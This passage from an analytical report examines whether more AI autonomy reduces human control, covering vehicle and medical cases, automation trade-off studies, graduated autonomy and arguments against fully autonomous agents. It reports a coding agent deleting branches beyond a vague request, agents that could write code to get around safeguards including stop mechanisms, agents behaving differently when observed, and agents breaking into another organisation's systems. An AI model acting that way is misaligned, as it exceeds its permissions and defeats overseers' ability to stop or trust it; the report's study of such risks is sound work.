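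A regulator or court could still decide that this falls short of effective oversight. It would have little basis for that decision, because the criteria for compliance are hard to turn into tests, according to Gaube and colleagues. Standards bodies could resolve much of this uncertainty by requiring companies to test their overseers with planted errors and publish the share they miss. If the standards require only a working stop button and a training course, companies that provide those will be presumed to comply, and anyone who thinks their overseers are ineffective will have to prove it.

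## Does more autonomy mean less control?

If control meant approving every action, more autonomy would mean less control by definition. Controllability is different, because people can sometimes stop a failure in time without having approved each step. On that measure, the cases vary widely:

| Case | Where the error arose | Who or what could notice it | Time available | Could anyone undo it? | Who could stop the system |
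|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car in Tempe | Path prediction that restarted with each new label | The operator | 2 to 4 seconds | No | The operator; Uber |
| Tesla's FSD in fog or glare | Obscured cameras, and software that detected this late or never | The driver, if the hazard was visible | About 2 seconds in thick fog, perhaps 6 in glare | No | The driver; Tesla; the regulator |
| Waymo car at a school bus in Austin | A remote agent's wrong answer | The agent, by looking again | As long as the car waited | No, though nobody was hurt | Waymo; regulators |
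| Waymo cars in freeway closures | Software that missed the closure or gave it too little weight | Passengers, road workers and police | Seconds | Only by leaving the closure | Waymo; California's regulator |
| AI scribe | The speech recogniser or the language model | The signing doctor, or anyone with the recording | Often hours | Yes, until someone acts on the note | The doctor |
| AI reading of mammograms | The AI's suggestion | The radiologist | Minutes | Yes, until the patient gets the result | The radiologist; the hospital |
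| Learned taxiing system | The network's position estimate | A runtime monitor or the pilot | About 8 seconds in the worked example | No, once the aircraft leaves the runway | The monitor; the pilot |
| Coding agent that deleted branches | A guess about what a vague request covered | The user or a screening model | Until the user approves, or almost none if the agent runs alone | Often, for a while | The user; the screening model |

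The level of autonomy is a poor guide to the other columns. Tesla's FSD is a Level 2 system, yet its drivers may have had only 2 seconds to act. Waymo's cars have no driver, but the company restricted their freeway driving within a day. An AI scribe writes the whole note, but the doctor has hours to correct it.

These cases involve very different tasks, however, and most were included because something went wrong. Experiments that vary only the amount of automation are a better test of whether adding autonomy reduces control.

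### The evidence for a trade-off

More automation is supposed to improve results while it works but make them worse when it fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues tested this by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, software might flag a patient's symptoms, diagnose the illness, recommend a drug and run the pump that delivers it. They counted automation as higher if it did more within a stage or extended to a later one.

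Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers compared rankings using a measure called Kendall's tau. Leaving aside ties, it is:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

A value of +1 means that the measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every increase. The averages were these:

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
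|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what was happening | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off seemed sharpest when automation went from supplying information to choosing actions. In six experiments that included both kinds of automation, τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. A person who still chooses each action has to keep track of the situation, which would explain the pattern. But the −0.90 apparently comes from only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure performance after a failure.

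Newer work supports the same conclusion. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people managed simulated air traffic with more or less automation. Those with less automation were faster to resolve conflicts that the automation missed.

Kendall's tau measures the order of results, not their size, so a slight decline at every step scores −1, the same as a disastrous one. A designer therefore cannot use it to judge whether the losses in rare failures outweigh the everyday gains. In addition, the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students.

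In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested whether more automation makes professionals worse at handling failures. Licensed nuclear crews followed realistic procedures in a full power plant simulator with different levels of automation. With more automation, the crews handled failures no worse, and their awareness of the situation improved. In an earlier exchange, the two had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not apply to them.

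In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant stuck while the computer that guided the crews kept working. They also objected that the study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. Its awareness test covered which readings mattered, not their current values. The crews' own ratings did suggest that automation left them less involved.

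The point about the valve is strong, because a good assistant should help when something else breaks. The trade-off concerns what happens when the assistant itself is wrong, as when a driver relies on FSD in fog. Even so, Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the effect holds in complex real work.

The link between more autonomy and less control is even less certain for generative AI. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that it can automate all four stages at once, for nearly a billion people. The older research studied people trained for a narrow task, though many were students who had practised it only for an experiment.

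### High automation with high human control

For Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the trade-off is not inevitable. He calls Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels "mind-limiting" because they put human control at one end of a line and automation at the other, so that more of one has to mean less of the other. He treats them as two separate dimensions:

| | Low human control | High human control |
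|---|---|---|
| High automation | Airbags, pacemakers | Cameras, surgical robots |
| Low automation | Clocks, mousetraps, landmines | Bicycles, pianos |

For most complex tasks, designers should aim for both high automation and high human control. A surgical robot, for example, automates part of the movement and lets the surgeon make a more precise cut. Shneiderman makes an exception for devices such as airbags, which have to act before a person could. These devices need extremely careful design, extensive testing, and monitoring once they are in wide use.

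He also thinks designers can give systems too much automation or people too much control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), which restates his framework, calls these risks over-automation and over-control. An example of over-automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had an automatic system that relied on a single sensor. The manual did not mention the system, and pilots were not trained to override it. An example of over-control is a train driver with complete control, who can take a curve too fast. An automatic speed limit would prevent this.

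These examples show that high automation and high control can go together, but some of them are easy cases. A photographer sees a bad picture at once and can take another. A driver in fog seems to have a high degree of control, with a steering wheel and a brake, but may not know the car has stopped detecting the road. To place a system on Shneiderman's control axis, a designer would have to measure what people manage to do with the controls.

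His claim is compatible with the 2014 results, which describe only the designs that researchers had tested; better ones may be possible. Onnasch and colleagues checked whether the type of display affected the trade-off and found no sign that it did, but they had too few experiments to rule it out. An AI scribe could provide a good test. If clicking on a sentence in the note played the matching seconds of the recording, the software would do just as much of the writing, but the doctor could check it far more easily.

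### Dividing the task, using fallible tools or waiting

*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) doubts that anything can directly cure the tendency to stop checking a reliable machine, and would avoid creating jobs that consist mainly of checking one. An organisation can divide the task so that the person and the machine each decide their own part, use a tool that is plainly fallible, or wait to use a machine until it is clearly better than a person.

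One proposed remedy is to divide the task between a machine and a person. The machine does the parts it does better than people, without anyone checking them as they happen, and the person concentrates on the rest. Dividing the task into smaller parts makes it more likely that a machine will be good enough at some of them. If both can do a part well, taking turns at it also keeps the person in practice.

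One example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which receives about 2 million injury claims a year and accepts about 96 percent of them. It planned to use software trained on 12 million past claims to check that each claim was complete, identify the type of accident and estimate the chance that the claim deserved approval. The software would immediately accept claims that it rated as likely to deserve approval or as simple, and send the rest to staff. It could not decline a claim, so its mistakes might cost the corporation money but could not deny an injured person support.

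Such a division could also make the staff's work less monotonous. Someone who reads every claim declines only 1 in 25. If the software correctly accepted 80 percent of all claims, staff would decline 1 in 5 of those that reached them, which would give them more reason to look closely. But they might also become too suspicious of claims the software had not accepted.

An obviously fallible tool is useful if it draws on information that a person could not process, such as the records used to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. Zerilli and colleagues also count tools with catch trials as fallible, because the planted errors make a reliable system less reliable. They urge caution because complacency may return unnoticed as the tool improves.

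The mammography experiment casts some doubt on this remedy. A tool's errors keep people alert only if those people find out about them, and inexperienced radiologists in the experiment missed most of the errors even though the suggestions were often wrong.

Waiting for a better machine requires deciding what it has to be better at. Zerilli and colleagues say it should be significantly better than people in the relevant domain or subdomain. Waymo's crash record suggests that its cars meet this standard in ordinary city driving, but their record around school buses and closed freeway lanes does not suggest that they meet it there. A company could therefore remove human supervision from one part of a job years before another.

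### Widening autonomy as a system proves itself

Organisations can also start with close supervision and relax it as a system builds up a good record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, observes that agents are moving towards "autonomy earned through demonstrated performance", and that regulation has not caught up.

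Graduated autonomy has been proposed as a response to people approving requests without reading them. Instead of approving every step, a person might review the plan, change a proposed action or redirect the agent partway through. The agent can help by flagging uncertainty and actions that are hard to undo. An operator would choose among these options based on the task's length and stakes.

Most people trust a new colleague with more as evidence of reliability builds up, and a system's autonomy can be extended the same way. This avoids having to choose one level of autonomy permanently, but it requires a rule for how much evidence is enough. Suppose a company wants to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of an agent's small payments are wrong before letting it make them alone. If the cases are independent and the checking is perfect, the company needs about 3,000 supervised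 payments without an error.

The checking will not be perfect, and a reviewer who misses errors makes the record look cleaner than it is. With no errors found, the highest plausible error rate is roughly:

3 / (number of payments × share of errors the reviewer catches)

If reviewers catch only 13.6 percent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with planted commands, finding no errors in 3,000 payments shows only that fewer than about 1 in 136 are wrong. With a checker that catches 89 percent, as Anthropic's automatic screening did, the same result would mean that fewer than about 1 in 890 are wrong. A company should therefore measure how well its reviewers catch errors before it relies on their record to loosen supervision.

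The record may also stop being relevant after a software update, as Waymo's record with school buses did. An agent that has drafted 3,000 good emails has shown little about how it would handle payments. Liu and Xu would tie authority to the risk of the task. AI could handle data entry alone and recommend content moderation decisions under supervision, but people would make the final decision in areas such as surgery. A company could combine the two approaches by requiring a longer record for riskier work and always requiring human approval for some of it.

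A good record is even weaker evidence if an agent behaves differently when observed. Bengio and colleagues call for evaluations that work even when a model can detect that it is being tested. Their advice on agents covers malfunctions, misuse and attacks, but not agents that work as engineered and pursue the wrong goals.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should never build fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. This definition excludes the many coding agents that write and run code within such limits.

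"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" describes five levels of agent. At the fourth, the developer decides which functions exist, and the agent chooses which to use, when and how. The developer can still prevent certain kinds of harm, for instance by giving the agent no way to contact outsiders. At the fifth level, the agent can write the missing function itself, which might let it get around a safeguard, including one meant to let people stop it.

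Mitchell and colleagues examined how different levels of autonomy would affect 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They accept that more autonomous agents could be more helpful and, if accurate, more efficient. But errors can build up over many steps, and risks to privacy, security and safety grow as people give up control. They found "no clear benefit" in moving from partial to full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they prefer agents that leave people some control.

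Their evidence comes from research, product descriptions and news reports. It doesn't compare how much harm agents cause at each level, so it doesn't show that risk rises with every increase in autonomy. A fourth-level agent with access to a bank account could do more damage than a fifth-level agent on an isolated computer. The argument is most convincing about the last step, because an agent that can remove its own limits makes every other safeguard less reliable.

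Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help people understand intelligence and compensate for human error, and that very capable AI might help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even such an AI should remain under some human control. It is hard to judge whether this would sacrifice much of the benefit, since people can give an agent a lot of freedom within fixed limits.

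The limits also have to work, because an agent that its developers consider limited may become fully autonomous in practice if it finds a way around them. OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face, where the four researchers worked.

### Intervening in each action or setting limits

Much of this disagreement depends on what people mean by control. Experiments on the trade-off test whether a person can step in after the automation fails. By that definition, the Tempe and FSD crashes support the view that automation reduces control, at least when people have only seconds to react. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is also mostly about a person's ability to step in.

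Control can also mean deciding in advance what a system may do. Liu and Xu describe how autopilots changed the pilot's job from carrying out each movement to setting boundaries. In this sense, people can let a system make many more decisions by itself without losing control, provided the boundaries hold. Mitchell and colleagues largely accept this, because the agents they prefer choose freely among functions that developers have provided. Their position is closer to graduated autonomy than their title suggests, but it differs on whether any record, however good, could justify removing the final limit.

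A limit should not rely on the same evidence as the system it restrains. Waymo's freeway restrictions were easy to enforce because the company only had to know which roads were freeways. A rule against using FSD in thick fog would be harder to enforce, because the system would have to detect the fog with the cameras that the fog obscures. The taxiing system's monitor can use GPS instead of the camera.

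Limits also have to be clear, unlike the request to clean up old branches, and someone has to foresee the need for them. Waymo had no reason to add special restrictions around school buses until its cars began passing the buses. People therefore still have to watch for new kinds of failure, but they can look for patterns over days or weeks instead of reacting within seconds.

### Average safety and failures nobody can correct

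Suppose one machine fails 100 times in a million trips and people correct 90 of those failures, so 10 cause harm. Another fails 5 times in the same number of trips, but nobody can correct those failures. If each uncorrected failure does the same harm, the second machine causes half as much harm as the first.

The case for accepting less control is strong. Human drivers also make fatal mistakes that nobody has time to correct, and requiring that someone be able to correct every machine failure could lead to more deaths. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes and the Swedish screening trial both support this argument.

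The comparison changes if uncorrected failures are sometimes much worse. Suppose one in ten of the second machine's failures does 20 times the usual harm:

5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20) = 14.5

The second machine now causes more harm than the first, which still causes 10 units. But the second machine fails severely only once in 2 million trips on average, so a record of 1 million trips has about a 61 percent chance of containing no severe failures. The average from such a record would look excellent because it would leave out the most important failures.

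It also matters whether someone can prevent a failure from happening again, as Waymo and California could by keeping the cars off freeways. When each failure does limited harm, a low average failure rate and a quick response to patterns of failure can make up for much of the lost chance to intervene.

They cannot do so when the first failure may be catastrophic. Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. A system that launched missiles automatically on such a warning might have worked correctly for decades until then.
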